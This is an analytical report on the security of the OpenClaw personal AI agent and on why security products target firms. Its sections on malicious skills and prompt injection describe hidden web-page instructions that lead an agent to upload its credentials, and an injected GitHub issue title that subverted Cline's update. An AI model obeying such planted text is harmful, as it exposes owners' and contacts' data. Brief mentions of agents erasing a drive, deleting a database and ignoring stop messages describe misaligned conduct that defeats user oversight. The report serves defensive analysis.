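We can also learn little from the counts about people who run agents at home. About half of the instances in the March search were on the cloud servers of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The renter of a server might be a hobbyist, a start-up or a department of a large firm. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so a laptop behind one would rarely show up in the search.

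On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 internet addresses probing the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that OpenClaw normally uses, and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software can use that port too, so some of the probing may have been unrelated to OpenClaw.

Keeping an agent off the public internet does not fully protect it either. Techzine describes a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent after its owner clicked a malicious link, even if the agent accepted connections only from the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw on 29 January, but most of the instances researchers had identified were running older versions.

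### Malicious skills

A user who installs a malicious skill gives it whatever access the agent has, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. Most OpenClaw skills come from ClawHub, a public repository where strangers can publish them.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found that it silently sent data to an outside server. The skill also contained text meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. Cisco's scanner flagged nine problems, two critical. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, adds that someone had pushed the skill to the top of the repository's rankings. A cautious beginner who assumed that other people had already checked the most popular skill might well have installed this malicious one.

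Published figures give only a rough idea of how common such skills are, because they count risky features and not harmful intent.

- CyberDesserts credits Snyk, a company that sells tools for finding insecure code, with the finding that 36% of all available skills carry a risk of prompt injection.
- Cyera counted 179 skills that download password-protected programs from elsewhere. A password on the file can keep a scanner from seeing what is inside.

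Calling a skill malicious implies that its author meant harm, but a risky skill may just be careless, for instance because it feeds web pages to the model without checking them. Honest authors occasionally have reasons for the behaviour that Cyera's category describes. Both figures also count the skills in the repository rather than how often they are installed, and a thousand bad skills that nobody installs would do less harm than one at the top of the rankings. It remains unknown how many users have installed a malicious skill.

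Malicious skills kept appearing after the initial publicity. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new cases, including two programs that steal passwords and other data from Macs. Automated scanning can catch some of these skills before anyone installs them.

Users who wanted more protection could run skills inside a sandbox, but until OpenClaw's developers released fixes on 23 April 2026, a malicious skill could still have stolen their credentials. The four flaws in Cyera's Claw Chain research included ways for code inside one of OpenClaw's sandboxes to read files outside it and to collect credentials.

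### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can leak credentials without an exposed interface or a bad skill. Ying and colleagues give the example of a web page containing hidden instructions for the agent to upload its own configuration file. The agent already has permission to read the file and send data, so the attacker doesn't need to bypass any access controls.

Simon Willison has a rule for recognising this danger. He calls it the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of the following:

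- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

Willison, quoted by Krebs on Security, warned in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily trick" such an agent into handing over the data. Newer models may well resist more of these tricks, but OpenClaw-type agents still mix trusted and untrusted text, so protection depends on the model detecting every trick.

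An email assistant meets all three conditions as soon as the user grants one ordinary permission, access to the mailbox. The inbox holds private data, including the password-reset links that open other accounts. Anyone who knows the address can add text to the inbox, and the assistant can send mail.

Taking away any one part blocks the theft but makes the assistant less useful. If the assistant can only write drafts, the user has to read and send every reply. This restriction works only if the assistant also can't browse the web, because a request for a web page can carry data out just as an email can. If it reads only mail from known contacts, it will miss new customers, and an attacker who has taken over a friend's account still gets through. Giving the assistant a separate mailbox, to which the user forwards selected messages, protects the main inbox fairly well, but the user then has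 to do much of the sorting that the assistant was supposed to take over.

The rule covers theft but not sabotage. An attacker can destroy an inbox just by getting text in front of an agent that has permission to delete mail, so a user who has blocked all outgoing messages could still lose their mail.

The clearest real attack of this kind hit people who had not installed OpenClaw. Cline is a coding agent whose developers used an AI model to sort problem reports that anyone can file on GitHub. According to the security firm grith.ai, whose account Krebs on Security summarises, an attacker hid an instruction to the model in the title of a report filed on 28 January. The attacker combined this with several other weaknesses to get altered code into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines.

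The affected developers had agreed to run Cline but also got OpenClaw, an agent that, in grith.ai's words, they had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". No setting in OpenClaw could have helped them, because they didn't know it was installed. The useful control belonged to Cline's developers, who could have barred their sorting assistant from running commands when it handled text from strangers. Krebs doesn't describe any theft through these copies of OpenClaw, so the documented harm is the unwanted installation and the work of finding and removing it.

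### A breach at a connected service

Credentials can also leak from a service the agent uses, however well the owner has configured the agent. Moltbook, a social network on which agents post and reply to each other, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had left all of the coding to an AI. Within days, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. It contained 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

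The 1.5 million leaked keys in the headlines were tokens for Moltbook itself. They allowed a stranger to post as any agent on the site but didn't open the owners' email or bank accounts, so in that respect the leak was less serious than the headlines suggested. Wiz also put the number of people behind the agents at 17,000, or an average of almost 90 agents each.

The private messages may have been more damaging. Wiz could read 4,060 conversations, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*. Anyone with such a key can run OpenAI's models at the owner's expense. The agents had put the keys in messages that their owners may never have read.

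Write access to the database created another risk. An attacker could have edited popular posts to include instructions, which agents across the site would have read. Any agent with access to private data and a way to send it out could have fallen victim to prompt injection, through a site its owner had good reason to think harmless. Wiz showed that posts could still be edited after a first attempt at a fix. Moltbook secured the data within hours of the warning, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Wiz's findings show what a stranger could have done before then, but they are not evidence that anyone other than the researchers did it.

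Users could not have secured Moltbook's database themselves. They could have limited the damage by giving the agent they sent there no other credentials, but that too required knowing about the risk in advance.

### One leaked token, followed outward

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper runs OpenClaw on a rented server, and the token for its control interface leaks. Anyone who finds the token can open the interface and read the configuration file, which holds the credentials for the bookkeeper's email, chat apps, cloud storage and AI model.

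Some of the loss falls on the bookkeeper. The thief may read years of private messages and take money from any account within reach. The bookkeeper has to cancel and replace every credential, which could take a day or more, and may get a large bill for use of the AI model. These are private losses, so a person deciding whether to bother with a safer setup has a reason to take them into account.

The rest of the harm is an externality, because it falls on people other than the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's contacts lose privacy first, since the agent's history also contains their messages and attachments. The thief can then write to them from the bookkeeper's real account, perhaps with new bank details for the next invoice. O'Reilly found that an exposed interface allows this kind of impersonation. No published account identifies a contact who lost money this way.

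Employers and clients can also be harmed. If the bookkeeper has connected a client's accounting system, the thief gets access to that too. Even a client with an excellent security team may miss the problem because, as CyberDesserts points out, scans of a firm's own network don't cover a freelancer's rented server. SecurityScorecard gives a similar warning about employees and suppliers who try out OpenClaw without approval. Both arguments are plausible, but they are based on what agents can access, not on a known breach. SecurityScorecard also has a commercial interest in its warning, since it sells a product to the firms it addresses.

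The company that supplies the AI model may also lose money. The thief's usage appears on the bookkeeper's bill, but if the bookkeeper disputes the charge and the company waives it, the company bears the cost of the computing. Moltbook's messages contained OpenAI keys, so such keys do leak from agents. No one has documented how often thieves use them or who ends up paying.

Strangers harmed by these leaks are the hardest victims to trace. A thief who controls the server can use it to attack other people or mine cryptocurrency. In February, Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard predicted that "somebody will try to make a botnet out of these exposures" (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers). Ying and colleagues write that poisoned skills have already turned users' devices into botnets, but they cite another source for this and give no numbers.

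A stolen model key could also help a thief attack strangers more effectively. Amazon described an attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries. The Krebs on Security account doesn't mention stolen keys, so the case shows only why an attacker would want access to a model.

The bookkeeper can stop most of their own losses by cancelling the credentials, but this doesn't help a client who has already paid a false invoice or a stranger whose firewall the thief has already breached. Cancelling the credentials also removes the bookkeeper's own reason to keep investigating, so they may never learn what happened to their contacts unless those contacts complain. Estimates of the value of better controls will be too low if they count only the bookkeeper's losses.

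Researchers have documented a narrower range of harm to outsiders than they warn about. Cline's update put an unwanted agent on thousands of machines, and Moltbook's database exposed other people's addresses and messages to anyone. The accidents are better evidence of loss to outsiders, because the rental firms that PocketOS served and the buyer who went to Matt Robb's building can be identified. Claims that stolen credentials lead to fraud against contacts, breaches at employers and attacks on strangers are mostly inferred from what the stolen access would allow.

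That gap in the record is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. A thief who uses an agent's own connections produces traffic that looks like the agent's normal work. The client who pays a false invoice sees an email from a real account and can't tell whether the bookkeeper chose a weak password, clicked a malicious link or left an agent's control page open. Any police report will probably describe invoice fraud without mentioning an agent.

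## Why users leave controls switched off

A control can fail a user because nobody has built it, because it is off, or because it is on and the user ignores it. All three happen with OpenClaw. It has no way to keep text from different tools separate. Its sandbox comes free with the software but does nothing until the user configures it. A user who turns on approval prompts may accept them without reading them.

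Adding missing controls or improving defaults won't make users read prompts they ignore, and adding more prompts would probably make the problem worse.

### OpenClaw's defaults, version by version

OpenClaw has had a sandbox since at least January 2026. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), from the documentation for version 2026.2.1, says that the sandbox is optional and that tools run directly on the user's machine when it is off. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which dates from after the August release of version 2.0, still says, "Sandboxing is off by default."

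Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), however, write in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that since the spring OpenClaw has automatically run commands in a sandbox if one is available. They probably misread a setting called "auto", which uses a sandbox only if one is already active. The sandbox itself stays off, so commands normally run on the user's machine. Their own audit of a Linux installation also found the sandbox off.

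Approval prompts are also off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a user can block all commands, allow only those on a list, be asked about anything not on the list, or let everything run. The default is to let everything run without asking. A copy of the documentation from spring 2026 states that no-approval mode "is now the default", which suggests that an earlier version was stricter. In OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers describe the missing prompts as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

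The Register correctly reported that OpenClaw's version 2.0 arrived with its sandbox off and stored secrets unencrypted. The sandbox was not new, but the Secret Store for passwords and keys was. According to OpenClaw's release notes (*v2026.8.1*), the store's contents are "not encrypted at rest" and depend on the computer's file permissions for protection.

The credential store still offers some protection. It can insert a key into an approved web request without showing the key to the model, so a deceptive email can't get the model to repeat it. The store protects much less against a program that can read the user's files. OpenClaw runs the agent's commands on the same machine by default, so those commands may be able to read the store too. Users can also keep credentials in plain text, because OpenClaw makes its safer references optional for each credential. It warns that these references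 reduce the risk only once the user has moved every supported credential over to them.

| Setting | Early 2026 | Spring and summer 2026 | After version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Optional | Off | Off |
| Network access to the interface | Own computer only | Own computer only | Own computer only |
| Approval prompts for commands | Apparently stricter | Off | Off |
| Stored credentials | Often plain text | Plain text allowed, safer references optional | Same, plus an unencrypted Secret Store |

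### Whether the interface was open to the network

Some accounts dispute the table's second row. A post on the site Beatmask, for example, claims that OpenClaw listened on every network interface by default, including the public internet, with authentication off.

The better evidence contradicts this. A security advisory that GitLab lists for versions up to 2026.2.9 describes the interface as local-only by default. So did Censys when it counted exposed instances in January, and so does OpenClaw's documentation from before and after version 2.0. Zheng and colleagues found local-only settings on both machines they audited. *Network Security*, an unofficial analysis, describes a fallback to all networks if the local address is unavailable, but calls this an extreme case and adds that OpenClaw won't start if the local setting resolves to an outside address. So the interface was local-only by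 default, at least from early 2026, and the fallback could explain only a few of the tens of thousands of exposed instances.

A user can still expose an instance by accident. Many people run OpenClaw in Docker, a program that packages software in containers. When Docker publishes a port, traffic can bypass the rules of a common Linux firewall, so a port may be open even though the user has set the firewall to block it. A reverse proxy, a server that passes outside requests on to the agent, can make strangers' connections look local unless it is set up correctly. OpenClaw's maintainers explain how to prevent both problems, but the Docker fix alone takes ten firewall rules.

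OpenClaw's defaults are much stricter about who can reach the agent than about what the agent can do. The interface requires a token. A stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves the code. But the agent runs commands without asking for approval. These defaults would suit an agent that acted only on its owner's messages, but OpenClaw's agent also reads web pages and emails, which can come from people the owner hasn't approved.

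### What other agents switch on

Muse is more cautious by default, because users don't have to find a setting to get its isolation or its prompts before sensitive actions. Dots can act only through the accounts a user connects. In both products, the most important safety decision left to the user is probably which accounts to connect.

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had many permission prompts to ignore, while new OpenClaw users had none. According to *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude Code could only read files by default and asked before changing them or running most commands. A sandbox was available, but the user had to turn it on.

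### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue is the tendency to read approval prompts less carefully as they accumulate. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who takes ten seconds to read each prompt spends about eight minutes a day on them and sees a harmful request about once every 20 working days. They could have approved all the other requests without reading them.

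After repeated approval prompts, the user starts to skim and approves anything that looks like the last few requests. The prompts also hold up the work because the agent waits for an answer, and a user who has to stay at the computer gains little from delegating a long task. If OpenClaw needs an approval and can't reach the user, it blocks the command by default. This is safe, but the user may come back an hour later to an unfinished job. The obvious next step is to click "always allow" or turn the prompts off.

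The user may have stopped reading approval prompts by the time a harmful request arrives. A prompt works only if the user reads it and recognises the danger. Someone who reads one prompt in four, and would recognise a harmful command half the time, stops one harmful command in eight. Training people to read more carefully would improve only the first of those rates. Tassos, the photographer whose drive Antigravity erased, might have approved the command even if he had read every word of it.

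Anthropic has published some of the few measurements of how users respond to permission prompts. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accept 93% of them. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a user who checked every request would also accept most of them if most were harmless. Measuring attention would require inserting requests that users should refuse and counting how many they accept.

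*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of that difference could arise because people who dislike approval prompts but won't turn them off stop using the product early.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many of them had probably switched to a different kind of supervision, watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may well be a sensible use of attention when the user can restore the code. It fails when the user can't stop the agent in time. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and Yue's agent carried on through three messages telling it to stop.

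A sandbox reduces the fatigue by making many permission prompts unnecessary. If the agent can change files only inside the project folder, it doesn't need permission for each change there. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, and a user might read the 16 in every 100 that remain. But that figure comes from the product maker's own staff, and a household agent that mostly sends emails and books appointments would benefit less, because a sandbox can't make an email safe to send.

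OpenClaw offers other ways to reduce repeated approval prompts. An "Always allow here" approval now covers one exact command in one folder. Since version 2.0, users can give a recurring task standing approval and revoke it later. An "auto" approval mode sends some commands to an AI reviewer, which allows them, refuses them or asks the user. These options save users' attention but make each remaining decision more important. A user who wrongly approves a nightly task may not see another prompt about it until something goes wrong.

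### What happens when beginners try to secure an agent

Zheng and colleagues studied people who would struggle with most of these settings. They identify three obstacles: not knowing about a risk, not knowing what to do about it, and not being able to carry out the fix. The researchers wrote a skill called Aegis4All to help. The user types "safe check" and gets a security score out of 100 and a list of problems. Two other commands add safety rules to the agent's files and display repair instructions.

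Researchers tested a scan-and-repair tool on ten volunteers with no background in computing, only one of whom had used an autonomous agent before. All ten completed the scan and made at least one repair, and the average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. The six who completed all the repairs were among the seven who said they basically understood the instructions. The other three found the instructions confusing. The researchers conclude that users have difficulty understanding the guidance rather than operating the tool.

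Between the start and end of the test, participants' confidence in configuring an agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 but remained the lowest-rated item. Their confidence that they were aware of the risks was the only item that fell, from 3.8 to 3.6. Some said they had thought they understood the risks until they worked through the repairs. With ten participants, a change that small could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible.

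The study shows that beginners can secure an agent when someone gives them the tool and asks them to use it, but not that they would do so at home, where nobody asks. It had no comparison group, and the skill that recommended the repairs also produced the score. Part of the skill's protection is 146 lines of written instructions to the model, which are not enforced. The skill also couldn't carry out one of the most useful repairs, moving OpenClaw to a computer account with fewer privileges, because that would have shut down the agent doing the work.

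Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar found a similar problem in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They asked twelve people who were used to email to play campaign volunteers and send a secret plan to their team using PGP 5.0, an encryption program whose graphical interface was then considered good. Only four signed and encrypted a message correctly within the 90 minutes allowed, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted.

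Those participants knew they were supposed to keep the message secret, so indifference can't explain their failures. Two of the three who exposed the secret noticed at once, but the third seems to have believed that the message was encrypted. A user who wrongly believes a protection is on has no reason to fix it. The same can happen today when a user relies on a firewall that Docker bypasses, or mistakes a written rule for an enforced limit. Whitten and Tygar also pointed out that security is rarely a person's main goal when using a computer. Someone who installs an agent to tidy their inbox has to put that off while they work on sandbox settings.

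### Misjudged risk or a fair trade

Users may leave controls off because they underestimate the danger. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's security problems are too complex for most average users to understand fully. The volunteers who lost some confidence in their awareness of the risks fit this explanation.

The other explanation is that users understand the danger but judge that the controls would take away what they want from the agent. Shea-Blymyer also told Fortune that an agent with wider access is more enjoyable to use but more dangerous. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, published by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, lists what OpenClaw needs to work as designed, including passwords, browser history and cookies. Taking those away makes the agent safer mainly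 because it can then do less.

OpenClaw's own advice shows how safety controls can make an agent less useful or take effort to set up. Its maintainers publish a "hardened baseline" that a user can supposedly apply in 60 seconds. This baseline blocks commands, scheduled tasks and access to files, leaving an agent that can chat and send messages. The maintainers suggest turning tools back on selectively, but then the user has to make the decisions that the baseline was meant to spare them. A milder "cautious" preset allows listed commands and asks the user about the rest. The user can apply this preset with a single command, but has to stop OpenClaw first if it is running.

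Some users have clearly weighed the risks. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* quotes one who admits that the agent could in theory drain his bank account. He reasons that a human assistant could also run off with his credit card or fall for a scammer, so he is exchanging one set of risks for another. The comparison is reasonable, since people do give assistants their passwords, but a human assistant is unlikely to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's email. He may also be right about his own risk and still overlook the harm a mistake would do to his contacts.

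Summer Yue's case is hard to explain by ignorance. Her job is making AI systems follow instructions, and she had tested OpenClaw for weeks. If expertise were enough to keep users safe, she should have been among the safest OpenClaw users.

But her case doesn't support the fair-trade explanation well either, because the agent would have been almost as useful to her with read-only access to her mail. She trusted a small test to predict what would happen in a much larger inbox, and relied on an instruction instead of restricting the agent's permissions. That seems a narrower mistake than misjudging the general danger of agents, and people who know a lot about AI can make it, especially after an agent has behaved well for weeks.

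Each explanation fits some controls better than others. Users can have good reasons to refuse a sandbox that breaks half the features, or a prompt before every command, and telling them more about the risks may not change their minds. Ignorance or misplaced confidence is a better explanation when someone skips a control that causes little inconvenience, such as a read-only credential for an agent that only needs to read. Zheng and colleagues recommend another such control, paying for the AI model with prepaid credit, so that a runaway agent stops when the balance reaches zero. If most informed users adopted the convenient controls and refused only the disruptive ones, that would support the explanation that they are making a fair trade between safety and convenience, but nobody has published figures on how many do.

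A user who has never opened the settings may not have decided to leave the controls off. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that the team behind version 2.0 had set out to simplify installation. An easier setup brings in people who know less about the software and have fewer reasons to look at its configuration, so their safety depends more on the maintainers' defaults. Version 2.0 added a choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, but sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions unless the user changes them.

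## Why security companies sell to firms and not to individuals

An employee who installs OpenClaw on an office laptop gets the same defaults as a hobbyist, with the sandbox and approval prompts off. But the employer can buy software that finds the agent, restricts what it does and records its actions. Security companies design most of these products for organisations, largely because of the cost of winning and serving each customer. Firms' needs also influence what developers build for OpenClaw itself, and individuals benefit from only part of that work.

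### What a firm can buy for its agents

Microsoft started selling Agent 365 to commercial customers on 1 May 2026. It is a control plane, a central place where a firm's staff can see and manage agents on many machines. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2026) names OpenClaw as the first agent it will look for on employees' own computers. Agent 365 and the security products it works with offer five kinds of control.

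- Discovery means finding agents that employees installed without telling anyone. Microsoft's software searches the firm's Windows computers for OpenClaw and can block the usual ways of running it.
- Identity and access management gives each agent its own entry in the firm's directory of accounts. Administrators can then restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it, according to a November update from Microsoft (2026).
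- Action filtering limits which websites an agent can contact and tries to stop malicious prompts from leading to harmful actions.
- Logging records what each agent did, so that staff can investigate afterwards.
- Central shutdown lets an administrator block or delete an agent. Microsoft's product page adds that rules can do some of this automatically, for example by expiring inactive agents.

Some of these functions were unfinished at launch. Microsoft planned a June preview of runtime blocking, which stops a coding agent when it shows signs of malicious behaviour, such as trying to copy sensitive data out of the firm.

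Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month. Microsoft includes it in Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle of office and security software that costs $99 per user per month, according to Rencore's *Understanding Microsoft Agent 365 pricing*. The licence belongs to a person and covers every agent acting for that person, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026). Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 May 2026* (2026) adds that there is no fixed cap on how many agents one licensed user can oversee. A firm whose 200 employees oversee 2,000 agents would pay $36,000 a year, or $18 per agent, while someone with a single agent would pay $180 a year.

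Even so, Agent 365 costs $15 a month, less than Muse's cheaper subscription, and Microsoft's announcement mentions no minimum number of seats. Price probably wouldn't stop a self-employed bookkeeper from buying it. But the product does little for someone who already knows which agent they run and would have to be their own administrator. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) sorted Microsoft's November announcements by what small customers can use and found that most were aimed at large ones. For instance, discovering agents on local machines requires a separate security product, Defender for Endpoint Plan 2.

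Small firms get some controls without the Agent 365 licence. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026) lists agent identities, a registry, basic usage figures and the ability to block or delete agents as part of a Microsoft cloud subscription. Microsoft is also testing a way for outside IT companies to manage agents for several customers from one place. A five-person business might get its controls this way, sharing an administrator with other small businesses.

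Large security companies have been buying smaller ones that make such controls. In July 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, whose software manages credentials for large organisations, and named AI agents among the identities the combined company would protect. In September 2025 Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, and CrowdStrike announced one to buy Pangea. Both start-ups made filters for the inputs and outputs of AI models. All of these companies sell mainly to organisations. The deals show what the buyers expect firms to spend, although CyberArk's existing business had little to do with agents.

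### The cost of winning a customer

Suppose a company sells a monitoring product for $60 per agent per year. A firm with 2,000 agents pays $120,000. The seller might spend $30,000 on meetings and a trial to win that contract and have $90,000 left in the first year to run the product. To earn the same revenue from individuals with one agent each, the seller needs 2,000 customers. If advertising and free trials cost $80 per new customer, the seller spends $160,000 to bring in $120,000 and loses $40,000 in the first year, even before paying for customer support.

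A seller that loses money on a customer in the first year can still profit if the customer renews. Suppose support costs $15 per customer per year, which leaves $45 of each payment. If a constant share r of customers renews every year, the average customer makes 1/(1 − r) payments. The seller recovers the $80 when 45/(1 − r) = 80, so about 44% of customers must renew each year. After support costs, the average customer brings in $112.50 at 60% renewal, which is a profit, but only $75 at 40%, which is a loss. The seller therefore loses money on people who try an agent for a month and lose interest, and there may be many of them, since far fewer people seem to use Muse each week than have set up an account.

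Firms also cost less to support relative to what they pay. A firm's IT staff answer most of their colleagues' questions and bring the seller only the ones they can't solve, while an individual has nobody else to ask. Explaining why an agent can no longer reach a mailbox takes the seller about as long for a customer paying $60 as for one paying $120,000.

A firm's buyer often has to satisfy an auditor, an insurer or a large client, who may ask how the firm controls its agents. A log gives the buyer something to show them, so a firm may pay for one even if nobody ever reads it. Microsoft appeals to this need in its launch announcement, which promotes consultants who help customers produce "audit-ready evidence". Nobody audits a hobbyist, for whom a log is worth buying only if it helps prevent or repair some harm.

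Perhaps most important, a firm's IT department can refuse to allow agents at all. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. In *‘A new OS for work’*, Constantin (2026) quotes the Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou as saying that the autonomy of long-running agents makes them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". Microsoft charges for its own workplace agents by usage, so reassuring an administrator can earn it money from the agents as well as the security product. Individuals don't need an administrator's approval, and many have installed OpenClaw with its sandbox off, so a vendor has less reason to expect that better controls would win it more individual users.

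### How firms' needs shape OpenClaw

In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, Palazzolo expected companies to respond to OpenClaw's security problems by pitching "enterprise-ready" versions. Microsoft Scout is one, though it grew out of a home assistant that Omar Shahine, a Microsoft employee, built on OpenClaw in his spare time. The assistant, called Lobster, handled travel and family reminders. According to Microsoft, Shahine gave it its own Apple ID and email address and split it into three agents, each with its own security profile and tools. After he presented it at work, Microsoft put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to its business software.

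Scout has protections that plain OpenClaw lacks. Microsoft treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted and keeps the agent's identity, tokens and policy outside it. Pirch and colleagues recommend a similar design. A deceptive email could still mislead the model, but the agent should have no file of tokens to send to an attacker. According to Microsoft (2026), Scout also applies a firm's data-protection rules before the agent sends or writes anything, and can require a person's approval for sensitive actions.

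A solo user would have trouble getting Scout, Microsoft's always-on AI agent. At launch in June, a firm had to join Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and set policies for its employees' devices. Each user also needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Business Chief's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams* (2026) quotes Shahine as saying, "Your company essentially hires your assistant." Microsoft has since renamed the agent Autopilot. On 17 November, Spataro announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) that it was starting to reach Frontier customers.

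Some of this work goes back into OpenClaw. Microsoft is contributing a feature that checks whether an installation's settings meet an organisation's security requirements. A hobbyist could presumably run the same check, but would first have to decide on the requirements.

Nvidia's NemoClaw is more useful to individuals, even though Nvidia also had firms in mind. *NemoClaw* (Nvidia, 2026) calls it an "enterprise-grade distribution of OpenClaw", and The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* (2026) presents it as an answer to corporate IT teams' worries. But it runs on home computers with Nvidia's RTX graphics cards, and Nvidia (2026) releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it free. Besides the sandbox and the network filter, it adds audit trails. Nvidia can afford to give it away because it sells the chips on which such agents run.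 The software's main drawback is its immaturity, as Nvidia's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes it as an early preview.

Red Hat, which sells business products built on free software, has engineers working on OpenClaw and on OpenShell, the sandbox inside NemoClaw. It plans to build OpenShell's isolation into its own platform for running agents across a firm's servers. Hobbyists also get the fixes to the shared code, but the tools for managing many people's agents at once are of little use to someone with one agent.

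OpenClaw itself has also moved towards serving organisations. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026) describes version 2.0 as a shift from a personal tool to one for teams. One of its new safeguards requires a second administrator to approve a request for administrator rights, and a person working alone has no second administrator. OpenClaw Enterprise, a separate free control plane that began at OpenAI, adds hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. Lin considers it ready for organisations to pilot internally, and a finished version is planned for late 2026.

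Firms may be paying for work that would otherwise not happen. Osawa and Drew reported in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that OpenClaw depended on volunteers who were struggling to keep up. OpenClaw's foundation says Atlassian, which makes software for teams, and other corporate partners pushed for better auditing and handling of secrets, both of which would also help hobbyists. The interests of firms and individuals differ most over defaults. A firm has staff who can switch on the sandbox, so it loses little if the sandbox is off by default. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw's features largely answer its critics on isolation, but that its default settings do not necessarily do so.

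### Which of these protections are free

An individual can put together a version of each enterprise control without paying for software.

| Protection | What the firm gets | Free option for an individual | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A search of every managed computer | Checking which programs run on one's own devices | A warning about an agent that arrives unnoticed, as OpenClaw did through Cline |
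| Identity and access | A managed identity for each agent | A separate email account for the agent, as Shahine set up | Narrow permissions, where a service doesn't offer them |
| Action filtering | Network rules that specialists maintain | NemoClaw's sandbox and network policy | Someone to adjust the rules when they block something useful |
| Logging | Records from all agents in one place | NemoClaw's audit trails | Someone else to read them |
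| Shutdown | One console for every agent | Stopping the program and cancelling its credentials | A second person who can act when the user is away |

Most of the gaps in the last column are in staff rather than software. A free tool doesn't come with anyone to watch it at night, and hiring someone would cost far more than any of the licences above. Even if Microsoft made Agent 365 free, most hobbyists would still have no one to run it. This weakens the claim that individuals lack controls because companies refuse to sell to them.

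### A model of who invests in safety

Economic theory offers another explanation for why firms get more protection. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the agencies money through penalties and lost reputation, but the provider doesn't pay for them directly.

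The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much training to add, and competes with the others for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm adds, n is the amount the provider has supplied, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suits the firm's particular task. The number b sets how much money is at stake in better training, β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. A firm adds data until the total k + n^ρ reaches a target that depends on its profits. If the provider supplies more, the firm supplies correspondingly less, but the total never falls.

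The main result is that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. Suppose a travel agency spends $100,000 on training, avoids $80,000 in accident losses and, because its costs are lower, takes $40,000 of profit from its rivals. The agency gains $20,000, but the industry as a whole loses $20,000. The provider may instead invest too little. If training would be worth $1 million to the agencies but the provider can recover only half of that in fees, it won't spend $600,000 on it, even though the provider and agencies together would gain $400,000.

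The model fits the market for personal agents poorly. It contains no security vendors, and its consumers are customers of the travel agencies who don't run agents themselves. Hobbyists have no rivals to take customers from, so they lack the motive that leads the firms to invest extra. The firms in the model also invest in training data, not in safety controls such as a sandbox or a log.

Part of the argument about the provider does apply here. A company that trains its model to resist prompt injection helps every OpenClaw user who connects to it, but it can recover only some of that value through its prices, so it may do less than its users would jointly be willing to pay for. Even firms may invest too little. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so a travel agency could invest more than the industry would want and still not enough for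 its customers.

### Antivirus and password managers as counterexamples

Security companies have sold to individuals for decades, and the business can be profitable. Norton and McAfee built large businesses on antivirus software for home computers. Gen Digital, which now owns Norton and Avast, reported revenue of about $3.9 billion for the year to March 2025, mostly from consumers. 1Password and Bitwarden sell password managers to households as well as firms.

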